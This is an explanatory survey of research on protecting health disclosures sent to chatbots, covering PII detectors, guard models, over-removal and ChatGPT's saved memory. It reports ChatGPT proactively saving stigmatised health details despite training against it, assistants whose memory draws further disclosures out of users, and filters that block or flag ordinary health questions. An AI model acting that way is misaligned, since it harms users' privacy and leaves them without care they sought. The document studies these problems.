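Presidio's score of 0.07 mostly reflects its standard rules, which look for details such as telephone numbers, not religion. Privacy Filter's 0.57 is more misleading. Privacy Filter has no label for religion or illness either, and Vats and colleagues attribute much of its score to its broad label for account numbers. The score is therefore not the share of diagnoses that Privacy Filter would catch.

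The large models followed the instructions and found most of the sensitive details. Vats and colleagues caution that this may be partly because such details are explicit in the invented records ("Religion: Catholic"), while patients often don't state them plainly. Two human annotators agreed only weakly on each detail's level (kappa of 0.25), so small differences in that column mean little.

Presidio found 23% of identifying details written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of the partial ones. Where a flag began and ended mattered more here than on SPY. When a flag had to match the label exactly, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171, while Sonnet's fell only from 0.636 to 0.602.

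Recall figures are hard to compare because some detectors flag text more readily than others, and one that flagged every word would have perfect recall. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, dealt with this by first limiting false alarms. They ran each detector on 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations and adjusted it until it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them for each kind of identifier. Then they measured recall on two collections of invented text. At that limit, a service with a million conversations a day could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them for each kind of identifier.

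Hsu and Berlin's own detector, built at Cisco, has 141 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Privacy Filter. The two detectors had only two categories in common, email addresses and telephone numbers. Cisco's detector had higher recall in three of the four comparisons, most clearly for telephone numbers in one collection (0.995 against 0.866). Privacy Filter did better on telephone numbers in the other collection (0.948 against 0.904). Cisco's detector also processed about ten times as many messages per second and needed a small fraction of the memory, which is an advantage for a filter that runs on a phone. However, it does not detect names or street addresses. It does detect patient numbers, but Hsu and Berlin had no comparable test for those.

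Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on 1.12 million examples from 77 public collections, after a language model had relabelled them all using one set of written definitions. They relabelled the test collections too, which greatly changed some scores. In one collection, the detector's recall for Social Security numbers was 0.923 with the new labels and 0.237 with the original ones, although its output was identical. Many of the original labels marked strings that nobody could classify from the sentence, such as the "passport number" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!". A detector's F1 score therefore depends nearly as much on the labels as on the detector.

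### Results on hospital notes

Most of the evidence from real medical writing comes from hospital notes, because researchers have long needed to remove patients' identities before sharing the notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) included Privacy Filter in a comparison on real nursing notes from intensive care, in which realistic fakes replace the original identifiers. Burkin also used clinical search queries written by GPT-4o.

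| Detector | Recall, nursing notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, invented queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
| deid | 97.3% | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| DeidSharp, fewer false alarms | 96.5% | 83.2% | 99.6% |
| DeidSharp, fewer misses | 98.9% | 54.3% | 99.7% |

Privacy Filter found 292 of the 889 identifiers (32.8%) in the nursing notes, even though Burkin counted an identifier as found if the filter flagged any part of it. It found 28.8% in discharge summaries with invented names and dates filled in. Every other detector in the table was designed for medical records. One of them, a rule-based program called deid that was published in 2008, found almost three times as many identifiers as Privacy Filter.

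Some of this comes from differing definitions. HIPAA's list includes any date more exact than a year, whereas Privacy Filter is meant to mark a date only if it identifies a private person. Nurses' shorthand is also very different from the text OpenAI trained the filter on. Patients don't write like nurses, so the 70.2% on the invented queries may be a better guide to how the filter would perform in a health chatbot. At that rate, again assuming independence, it would remove every identifier from only about 17% of messages that contain five.

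The comparison favours two of the other programs. One, deid, was developed on these same nursing notes. The other, DeidSharp, is Burkin's own program, which Burkin adjusted after examining its mistakes on a separate half of the notes. DeidSharp combines fixed rules with Gemma 4, an open language model small enough to run on one graphics card inside a hospital. Its results are encouraging because a hospital can get high recall without sending the text to anyone.

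Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, used 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, with the original identifiers still in them. They did not test Privacy Filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 88.3%. TiDE, Stanford's program for medical records, had a recall of 75.9%, although the researchers ran it without the list of patients' names that it normally uses.

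Sonnet's misses included local names that outsiders wouldn't recognize, such as "TCH" for the hospital. When the researchers named these kinds of identifier in the prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61 it had missed. The people who labelled the notes had also overlooked some identifiers of these kinds. An expert checked 49 of the models' supposed false alarms and judged every one to be a real identifier. After the researchers corrected the labels on ten notes, Sonnet's recall on them with the original prompt fell from 0.972 to 0.847. They had chosen the notes with the most disagreement, so the fall elsewhere would be smaller, but a recall of 96% on real notes may still be an overestimate if humans missed identifiers there too.

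None of these studies used messages that patients had sent to a chatbot. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and it exists partly because of privacy, since someone has to read and label real messages before testing a filter on them.

### What over-removal does to medical advice

If a filter removes too much, the patient may get worse advice. Software that recognises names is especially prone to this in medicine. Palacios and colleagues tested a general name recogniser combined with fixed patterns, an approach much like Presidio's. It produced 7,832 false alarms in 100 notes because it mistook medicines, diagnoses and body parts for names. If a filter made the same mistake in the man's message, the chatbot would read that a doctor "put me on [NAME] last month and now I can't stop gambling". It might well offer sensible advice about gambling without mentioning the tablets.

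Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured this kind of damage in 204 real letters referring patients to rheumatologists and in 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. On the letters, Presidio had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.17, so about five in six of the words it removed did not need removing. A physician and a computer scientist then reviewed 500 wrong removals by each of three detectors on each set of documents and judged whether they had changed clinical information.

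The share with changes was between 3% and 18% in the letters and between 50% and 89% in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of these changes as having a high clinical impact.

Llama 3.3 did the least damage to the letters, even though it had the highest share of harmful removals. It wrongly removed only about 2,400 words or parts of words, of which 18% were harmful. The combination of Presidio and a medical language model wrongly removed about 29,600, of which 3% were harmful. If the samples were representative, that comes to roughly 430 harmful removals for Llama and 830 for the combination. Precision measures only the number of false alarms, but the harm done by each one also matters.

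Researchers cleaning records can usually tolerate some lost detail, but a chatbot has to answer from what is left. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model answered general prompts before and after a filter replaced identifying details with placeholders. A judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt 75% to 80% of the time. The test used very small models and at most 50 prompts of each kind, so it suggests that filtering makes answers worse but does not establish by how much.

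Stronger models seem to need fewer personal details. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the most private version of each prompt that still produced an equally good answer. In everyday conversations, they could delete 85.7% of the personal details for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for a very small model. This is encouraging for filtering names and addresses. But they found these versions by repeatedly testing the answers, which a filter can't do before it sends a message. When they asked the models to predict which details were unnecessary, the models usually kept too much. *PII-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models are adequate at finding personal details but much worse at telling which ones a question needs.

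The safest approach for a health chatbot is probably to remove names, contact details and record numbers automatically, and to leave ages, medicines and the timing of symptoms alone. Privacy Filter has a label for dates, so the timing of symptoms needs care. If a patient writes "my rash began on 3 March, two days after the first dose", removing the date would lose useful information. Replacing it with "day 3 of treatment" would protect the patient nearly as well and keep what a doctor would want to know, but none of the detectors tested here does this by default.

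### One layer among several

Developers can reasonably reply to all these figures that nobody should rely on a filter alone. De Bourcy and colleagues recommend Privacy Filter as one of several layers of protection, and Hsu and Berlin call their detector "one part of a larger privacy system". If a filter removes 80% of the names from a log that few people can read and that the operator deletes after 30 days, a thief who copies the log gets far less than he would without those protections.

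Adding a second detector also helps, but less than it would if the two detectors' misses were independent. In Burkin's development tests, a medical name recogniser found 87.0% of identifiers and the language model found 95.6%. Together they found 98.7%. Had their misses been independent, they would have found 99.4%, with about half as many misses. Precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1% for the pair, because every detector adds its own false alarms. Palacios and colleagues found that four leading models shared about a fifth of their misses, mostly partial dates and local names. Asking a model to check its own work can make results worse. When Burkin had the language model review its findings, it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

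A clinic has the name, date of birth and record number of any logged-in patient on file, so its software can easily search for those exact details and remove them. A general chatbot lacks this protection. DeidSharp includes this step, but Burkin could not test it because the notes came without the patients' records. The step would not remove relatives' names, which a general detector would still have to find.

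The argument for using several layers is weakest when they all miss the same kind of disclosure. A second or third identifier detector would not flag "I can't stop gambling", so catching that kind of disclosure requires a moderation layer that judges what a passage is about. Human review, which OpenAI's developers recommend for medical use, suits a hospital preparing records for research. It works less well in a live conversation, because the patient is waiting for an answer and checking each message for leftover names would expose it to another stranger.

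## Moderation of health disclosures that contain no name or number

Studies of real chatbot conversations have found many sensitive facts that come with no identifier, such as "I can't stop gambling". A guard model could in principle catch them, but common guard models mainly detect dangerous content. Some have no privacy category, and the others hardly cover people describing their own illnesses.

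### Sensitive facts in real conversations

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users received free access to the models in return for letting researchers share their conversations. WildChat's makers had already run Presidio over the text to remove personal details.

The researchers took 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address. They used Microsoft's Azure detector to find identifiers and GPT-4 to label 11 sensitive topics, such as health, finances and erotica. The detector found identifiers in over 70% of the conversations. This overstates the danger, because the detector also counted fictional characters and mistook some computer code for web addresses.

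Almost 15% of the conversations mentioned a sensitive topic that isn't an identifier, and 4.1% (about 205) involved healthcare. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, and the detector found nothing to remove.

The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's positive labels for each topic and found that 87% were correct on average. They didn't check the conversations that GPT-4 had left unlabelled, so the number of missed disclosures is unknown. The healthcare label also covers questions such as the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia, which may not concern the user personally. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide.

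*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found fewer health disclosures in 100,342 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that users had shared by link and search engines had indexed. The study first used fixed patterns to find details such as email addresses and replace them with placeholders. It then used a language model to look for disclosures that depend on context, including combinations of details that could identify someone.

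About 8% of the conversations posed a privacy risk, and only 3% of the private details found in them concerned health. People chose to share these conversations, so they probably held back the most embarrassing ones. The study also counted only disclosures that seemed risky, while the WildChat study counted every conversation on a sensitive topic. The method agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time, so neither study gives a precise rate.

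The timing of the disclosures matters more for filtering. In longer conversations, 60% of private disclosures came in the final quarter. A person might mention their town in the second message, their job in the ninth and their diagnosis in the twentieth. A filter that checks each message separately would never check all three together.

### What cleaned medical text still reveals

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much someone could learn from medical text after a program had sanitized it. The study used patient profiles from MedQA, a collection of questions from US medical licensing exams.

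The imagined attacker knows three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record. Software searches the cleaned collection for the record that best matches those facts. A language model then compares that record with the patient's original profile, one claim at a time, to see how much of the original it reveals. To measure how much useful information is lost in cleaning, the researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B answer the exam questions from the cleaned profiles.

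| Cleaning method | Original information still recoverable | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Azure identifier removal | 74% | 67% |
| Cleaning and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% |
| Making personal statements vaguer | 45% | 62% |
| Synthetic profiles with added noise (ε = 1,024) | 10% | 42% |

The attacker's three facts alone revealed about 20% of the original information, so most of the 74% came from the cleaned text. With three randomly chosen facts, the attacker found the right record 92% of the time in the original collection and 79% of the time after Azure cleaned it.

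Xin and colleagues present the 74% as a failure of Azure's tool, which is a little unfair because the tool had little to remove. Exam profiles typically begin with something like "a 21-year-old man" and rarely give a name. The profiles are therefore a good test of how much a medical story reveals without identifiers. But the test made the attack easier than it would usually be in practice, because it took the attacker's facts from the record itself. A neighbour might know that a man had lost his job, but probably not that his lungs sounded clear. Azure's tool also left 74% recoverable in a separate test on WildChat conversations, although the attacker's three facts alone revealed 35% there.

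The methods that roughly halved the leak also made the answers worse. The model answered 44% of the questions correctly without a profile and 69% with a full one. Making personal statements vaguer lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, more than a quarter of the 25-point gain. The noisy synthetic profiles leaked least, but the model was slightly less accurate with them than with no profile.

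*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues more generally that no specification can pick out private information in free text, because whether something is private depends on context. This seems to be a good reason to doubt that cleaning text can guarantee privacy, but a filter can still be useful without that guarantee.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how Llama Guard 4, an open guard model with 12 billion parameters, classifies messages. The model receives a prompt containing a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and for an unsafe message, a second line lists the categories violated, such as "S7" for privacy. Developers can run it on the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and they can rewrite the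 categories without retraining the model.

Whether a message is flagged usually depends on a threshold. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can read the probability of "unsafe" and flag the message only if it exceeds the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category, along with a yes-or-no flag. Developers can set their own thresholds, though they may have to adjust them when OpenAI updates the model.

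Lowering a guard model's threshold for flagging prompts catches more harmful prompts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports results for an older guard model on harmful medical prompts. The model caught 50.4% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and 73.0% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5%. If a service received 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the lower threshold would catch about 23 more harmful prompts and wrongly flag 400 more harmless ones.

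Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", and developers can treat the controversial label as either safe or unsafe. Treating controversial prompts as unsafe raised the largest version's F1 score from 76.0 to 91.4 (out of 100) on one set of prompts but lowered it from 82.8 to 68.9 on another. The best setting therefore depends on what users write and on what the people who labelled the test prompts considered harmful.

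A guard that checks the chatbot's answers can also act too late. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the model has finished its answer, so a product that displays each word as the model produces it may already have shown a private detail. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by checking the answer as the model writes it.

### What the privacy categories cover

| Guard | Categories | Privacy category | Covers users describing their own illness? |
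|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Sensitive personal information about private individuals | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | None | Only if they say they are harming themselves or intend to, which includes eating disorders |
| Qwen3Guard | 9 | Unauthorised sharing of personal information, including medical records | Apparently not |

Meta's definition covers what "AI models should not create", so it fits a chatbot revealing a neighbour's diagnosis better than a patient mentioning their own. The fuller definition that NVIDIA publishes for Llama Guard 4 covers information that could undermine someone's "physical, digital, or financial security". It omits embarrassment and the loss of a marriage, which people often fear when a diagnosis becomes known. A developer can still apply the category to a user's messages, but applying it literally might flag messages from almost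 any patient.

Of the three categories, only Qwen3Guard's mentions medical records. It would fit a request to publish someone else's records much better than a user's description of their own illness, because that user has authorised the sharing.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, found the same pattern in a broader review of 17 safety policies, filters and tests. They could classify 144 of the 174 categories they examined. Of those, 104 described what a model writes, 25 described what a user intends, and 15 concerned the user's own situation or how the system affected the user. Only two of the 15 dealt with users disclosing personal information, and both came from research on children's safety, not from a working filter.

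Their main concern is children who mention abuse, which is a different problem from unintended disclosure but has a similar cause. Developers built these filters mainly to stop chatbots from producing harmful text, which doesn't include a patient's account of an illness.

### Measured detection of private information

Detection scores for the privacy categories are hard to find. Qwen Team tested several guards on general collections of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 79.4 on English prompts, and Llama Guard 4 had 75.9. These averages mix violence, hate and other harms, so a guard could score well and still miss most private information. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score for each category, but the service has no privacy category.

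OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger of these two guard models scored 0.925 for "personal-data" on one test. The score is the share of the model's replies that were not unsafe when OpenAI used it as an ordinary chatbot. It doesn't measure how well the model detects personal data in other people's messages.

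The same report does measure how well the models follow written policies. OpenAI trained them to read a policy supplied by the developer and reason about whether a message violates it, so a developer could write one about health disclosures. When given several policies at once, the larger model labelled a message correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. A single wrong label counted as a failure for the whole message, so accuracy on individual policies was probably much higher. Current models may also do better. The test didn't measure privacy separately either.

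### One message through three filters

Suppose someone writes to a health chatbot: "I'm the only vet in Ashcombe and I've just started dolutegravir. Can I still take my magnesium tablets?" The message contains no name, but anyone in Ashcombe would know who wrote it. Dolutegravir is an HIV medicine. Doctors also prescribe it after a possible exposure to the virus, so the vet may not have HIV, but a neighbour would probably assume they do.

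An identifier detector might mark the town. OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for private addresses and might treat a town's name as one. A detector that follows the HIPAA list should remove it, since the list covers places smaller than a state. Removing "Ashcombe" would make it much harder for a stranger to identify the vet, but it would help less against an employee of the operator who lived nearby, or if the vet had mentioned a local landmark earlier in the conversation. The detector would not remove "vet" or "dolutegravir".

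A general guard would probably pass the message, since none of OpenAI's 13 categories fits it and Llama Guard's privacy category fits it poorly. But Llama Guard might well flag the chatbot's answer. The answer should tell the vet to take dolutegravir and magnesium some hours apart, because magnesium can stop the body from absorbing the drug properly. That is medical advice, and Llama Guard's standard list includes a category for "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice".

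A model instructed to judge context could do better. The developer's policy might allow health details when users ask about their own care, but require a warning when other details would let local people recognise them. Under that policy, a good model should flag "the only vet in Ashcombe" because it identifies one person and isn't needed for the question. It could suggest sending only "I've just started dolutegravir. Can I still take my magnesium tablets?", which would get the same answer.

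These outcomes follow from the written definitions, not from tests. Mollaeefar and colleagues' system looked for such combinations, and its 77.5% agreement with experts suggests the task is feasible but mistakes would be common. The context-judging model would also need information about who can read the conversation, which the vet's message doesn't include.

### Blocking questions about care

A filter that blocked health topics as too sensitive would do the most harm to people with the most private questions, because it would protect their privacy only by making the chatbot useless to them. Someone who needs to know whether bleeding after an abortion is normal may have nobody else to ask. Some of the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed already held back questions about reproductive health.

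General filters risk removing too much. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for a user and have to decide which personal details to pass on. Adding an outside filter cut the average leakage rate from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of useful results fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about what the task required, so it removed details that the recipient needed. Instructions that made the agents consider, among other things, who would receive the information also reduced leaks, without making the results less helpful.

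Training a guard on medical cases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tested whether guards could spot dangers specific to an individual patient. Extra training increased the share of these dangers that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found from about 5% to 90%. But the trained guard flagged an average of three kinds of danger per patient, when almost every patient had only one labelled, and its precision was 32%. Some of the extra warnings may have been correct, because the labels covered only the decisive dangers. Still, patients would probably learn to ignore a privacy filter that warned them this often.

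Developers can flag content without blocking it. They can also delete the medical advice category from Llama Guard's list or write an exception, as OpenAI has done by excluding sex education and wellness from its "sexual" category. Egal and Taskin write that every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to trigger blocking, filtering or refusal. OpenAI's guidance, however, describes its scores as signals for the developer's policy, not automatic decisions to block.

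That reply is convincing if the developer uses the flag to limit what happens to the message afterwards. The chatbot could answer the vet's question in full, while the software kept the exchange out of saved memory and training data and deleted it from the log sooner. A false alarm would then do very little harm, because the patient would still get an answer, so the developer could set a low threshold and catch more disclosures. This design appears to be untested, and it works only if the operator is willing to keep less data.

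### Who reads a flagged message

Moderation also creates a privacy risk, because software has to process a disclosure to classify it. If the guard runs on another company's server, that company receives the disclosure too. People may also read it. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results for logging, audit trails and queues for human review. It also says that its moderation model's training data combines "de-identified real-world data" with expert annotation.

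De-identified text can still expose someone like the vet. The results from Xin and colleagues suggest that removing only direct identifiers would leave most of a medical story in place. A guard that accounted for context well could increase the risk of exposure. It would flag the vet's message because local people could recognise the writer, and an operator who sent every flagged message to reviewers would be sending them the most identifiable ones.

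Operators can avoid this by keeping privacy flags out of the review queue. A person may need to look at a threat of suicide, but software can delete a message about HIV treatment sooner than usual without anyone reading it. Operators would still need some messages labelled by people to test the filter, which they could get from volunteers or write themselves.

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest detecting disclosures on the user's own device and warning the user before anything is sent. They more strongly recommend local models and encrypted data, which they prefer to measures that put surveillance of users first. A filter on the device could also store the whole conversation and check for combinations of clues across messages without giving the operator another copy. Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend similar warnings during a conversation and a scan before a user shares it by link.

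Suitable models exist, though the better ones need powerful hardware. Meta suggests a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 for small devices, but its standard categories have the same gap. The smaller of OpenAI's policy-reading guards fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. It could therefore run on a good gaming computer but not on most phones. OpenAI warns that these models can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may do better on complex risks.

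*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested models that run on an organisation's own computers and replace personal details with realistic fake ones. On more than 10,000 customer service conversations, the models removed 99% of the labelled identifiers, compared with 56% for Presidio and 65% for a Google tool. One of the models had only 7 billion parameters, so a good home computer could probably run something similar.

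But the method would be dangerous in a health chatbot without changes. The model's instructions are to replace every number with a realistic fake, which could turn a dose of 50 mg into 80 mg before the chatbot assessed whether the dose was safe. The test also covered only details such as names, addresses and order numbers, so it provides no evidence about diagnoses.

A filter on the user's device can remove "the only vet in Ashcombe" before the message reaches the operator, but it has to leave in "dolutegravir", an HIV drug, because the chatbot needs the drug's name to answer. The name would stay private only if the whole chatbot ran on the vet's own computer, and a model small enough to run there may give worse medical advice.

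## ChatGPT's saved memories and its separate health space

A chatbot may keep the name of a drug in its saved memory for later conversations. OpenAI has built a separate space in ChatGPT meant to stop health facts from appearing elsewhere.

### How saved memory works

Saved memory is a form of retrieval in which the documents are notes about the user's past. In the older version of ChatGPT's memory, the model could write a short note when a message seemed to contain something worth keeping, such as "takes aripiprazole" for the man with the gambling problem. The software stored these notes in a list that he could open and edit in his settings.

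Some memory systems keep a summary of each conversation and add only the few closest to the new message to the prompt, rather than all their notes. They find these summaries with a similarity search, much as a RAG system does with drug leaflets.

The safeguards that suit a clinic's retrieval database offer little protection here. Restricting each search to the user's own records changes nothing, because every note is already about him. The model writes the notes itself, so nobody vets them. The usual danger is that the chatbot brings up an accurate fact about the user in the wrong conversation, as it did when the man's daughter was looking over his shoulder.

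OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's memory works in 2026. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) quote the company's description of "dreaming", a background process that combines what it learns from many conversations. They report that by September ChatGPT was showing users a summary by default instead of separate notes, although users could switch back.

### What people told ChatGPT

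The same study provides the largest body of evidence on health details in the older system. Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants signed up through Clickworker, an online platform for small paid jobs, and uploaded their full chat histories in February 2026. Software replaced names, places and telephone numbers with placeholders. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, then sorted the health disclosures in users' messages into seven categories and scored the privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

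About 21% of the conversations contained a health disclosure, roughly five times the 4.1% that Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, since Zaman and Hoque counted diets, workouts and ages given as background to a medical question. Only about 7% scored 3 or higher on their scale, the level where active symptoms begin. They also told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user stated otherwise, so a nursing student's homework could count as a disclosure.

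The two highest scores cover named hospitals and doctors, patient numbers, and stigmatised conditions such as HIV or addiction. Conversations with these scores made up 3.62% of the total and 5.5% of those in Brazil, compared with 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries. Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public health care push Brazilians towards ChatGPT. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

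The two researchers also checked 200 of the model's labels and judged 94% to be correct. They drew the sample from across the seven health categories, so it gives little idea of how many disclosures the model missed. Software had already removed names and places from the conversations, and the highest scores depend partly on those details. The model may therefore have missed some hospitals, and the true share of high-risk conversations could be well above 3.62%.

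### Whether memory concentrates the risk

The researchers found 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 of the users. They conclude that ChatGPT's memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits and makes people easier to identify. Some of their examples fit this description. One entry, with the personal details changed, recorded that the user was receiving treatment for opioid addiction. Another recorded a dry cough and an evening fever as if they were lasting traits.

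The totals give much less support, since high-risk entries made up 3.63% of memories, almost exactly their share of conversations. The results by category also conflict, depending on the denominator. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Kind of detail | Share of health disclosures in conversations | Share of health disclosures in memories | Share of all conversations | Share of all memories |
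|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or job | about 40% | 62.3% | about 8% | 25.6% |
| Symptoms | 16.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatised conditions | 8.1% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Hospitals and doctors | 8.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Direct identifiers, such as patient numbers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Symptoms were rarer in memory by either measure, the opposite of what one would expect from the conclusion. Stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the health disclosures in memory but about the same share of all entries. Direct identifiers were more common in memory, though that comparison is based on 68 entries from text that software had already tried to strip of identifiers.

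The two sets of shares differ because the model labelled 41% of memories as health disclosures, which looks too high. It also gave 82% of memories a score of 1 ("no risk"), which the instructions reserved for text with no personal health information, so at least 1,608 memories received both a health label and a score of 1. Many of these were probably notes of someone's age or job with no medical connection. Counting only memories that scored 2 or more as health disclosures lowers the share to 18% of all memories, slightly less than the 21% of conversations.

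A better argument for the researchers' worry is that equal shares mean sensitive facts are packed more tightly in memories than in conversations. A memory is usually a sentence or two, while a conversation in the study contained about six messages from the user on average. Users with memories had about nine entries each. A jealous partner who picked up an unlocked phone could read nine entries in a minute but would need hours to read the conversations behind them. However, these 766 users had only 256 high-risk entries in total, so at most about a third of them had any.

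### Saving without being asked

Zaman and Hoque also searched the message just before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, accepting near matches to allow for misspellings. Only 4.64% of the memories followed such a request, and the researchers classed the other 95.36% as automatic.

The true share of automatic memories is probably a little lower, because the search could miss requests that used none of the usual words, such as "from now on, assume I'm diabetic", and it didn't cover Nigerian languages such as Hausa. But only a very large number of missed requests would change the basic result. The figure covers memories of every kind, and the researchers don't give a separate one for health.

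They present this as a gap between what OpenAI told users and what ChatGPT did, quoting a help page that told users they could teach ChatGPT something new "by simply saying it". That is a little unfair, because their own appendix includes another passage from OpenAI's help pages, which said that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, though most users probably hadn't read it.

OpenAI also wrote in the same appendix that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. This is harder to reconcile with the results. High-risk details were as common in memories as in conversations, and the memories included 135 entries about stigmatised conditions. Users may have asked ChatGPT to save some of these, but they so rarely asked it to save anything that their requests probably don't explain most of them. Even if the training had some effect, ChatGPT still saved a lot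 of sensitive information.

Zaman and Hoque found that the file users can download from ChatGPT no longer seems to contain their memory entries, which makes the study hard to repeat on the newer system. Outside researchers have lost the simplest way to find out whether the switch to summaries made memory safer or riskier.

### How a remembered detail draws out more

A saved fact can also affect what the user reveals next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested this in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* with 300 simulated users, all played by Claude Sonnet 5. Each had 24 personal attributes taken from a real but anonymous US census survey record, including age, income, job, disability and health insurance. The attributes included no diagnoses, so the results apply to health chatbots only by analogy.

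Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant about everyday requests. After every conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary. In one condition the assistant could read the earlier summaries while it talked, and in the other it couldn't, but the software kept them in both. The model then tried to infer all 24 attributes from the accumulated summaries. Leakage is the weighted share it got right:

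leakage = average over users of Σ wₐ × cₐ

Here cₐ is 1 if the model inferred attribute a correctly and 0 otherwise. The weights wₐ add up to 1 and are smaller for attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Some attributes have only two possible values and are easy to guess, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

The researchers also tried two filters on the user's messages. The first rejected any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, and the second also rejected messages that hinted at one.

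| Assistant | No filter, without → with memory | Statements filtered, without → with memory | Hints filtered too, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% → 56% | 45% → 51% | 43% → 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% → 65% | 52% → 58% | 46% → 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% → 56% | 46% → 51% | 44% → 45% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% → 60% | 49% → 54% | 45% → 48% |

Memory increased leakage even when a filter blocked every explicit statement it recognised. In one simulated conversation, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the summary included this. In a later conversation, the assistant gave advice that assumed the user did shift work. The user went along with this and added a new detail, which the next summary included.

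When statements were filtered, users left 90% of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected, and some were recorded as facts. The same cycle could happen with the man asking about his tablets. If ChatGPT suggested a budget "that keeps you away from betting sites", he might well answer that his wife had already taken over the bank account.

The timing of the extra disclosures supports this explanation. Users revealed an exact value in their opening message about equally often with and without memory (21.2% and 20.5%). A gap appeared only after the assistant had replied (18.5% with memory and 12.1% without). In a further test, the researchers deleted the assistant's references to certain attributes for ten conversations. Later disclosures of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message would predict, so each reference seems to make further ones more likely.

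Refusing to answer didn't reliably protect users. When users who had a disability declined to discuss it, the model's next guess tended to become more accurate, and when users without one declined, it tended to become less accurate. The two changes differed by 21 percentage points for disability and 33 points for being uninsured. A model that draws inferences from a refusal may reveal a condition the user has or wrongly attribute one to them.

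The simulated users might be more agreeable than real people, so Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot with eight human participants. Each had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives, with memory switched on and off in blocks of five, and was asked not to state any of eight attributes. For all eight participants, more attributes were first correctly inferred with memory on than with it off, for a total of 31 compared with 7. Seven participants had at least one correctly inferred attribute that they couldn't remember stating. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

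### Changing what the assistant refers to

The filters in the experiment were stricter than any real product's could be. The filter that looked for hints had the user's true attributes, which a real filter wouldn't have. Blocking hints also removed most of the benefit of memory, because the assistant had less information to use.

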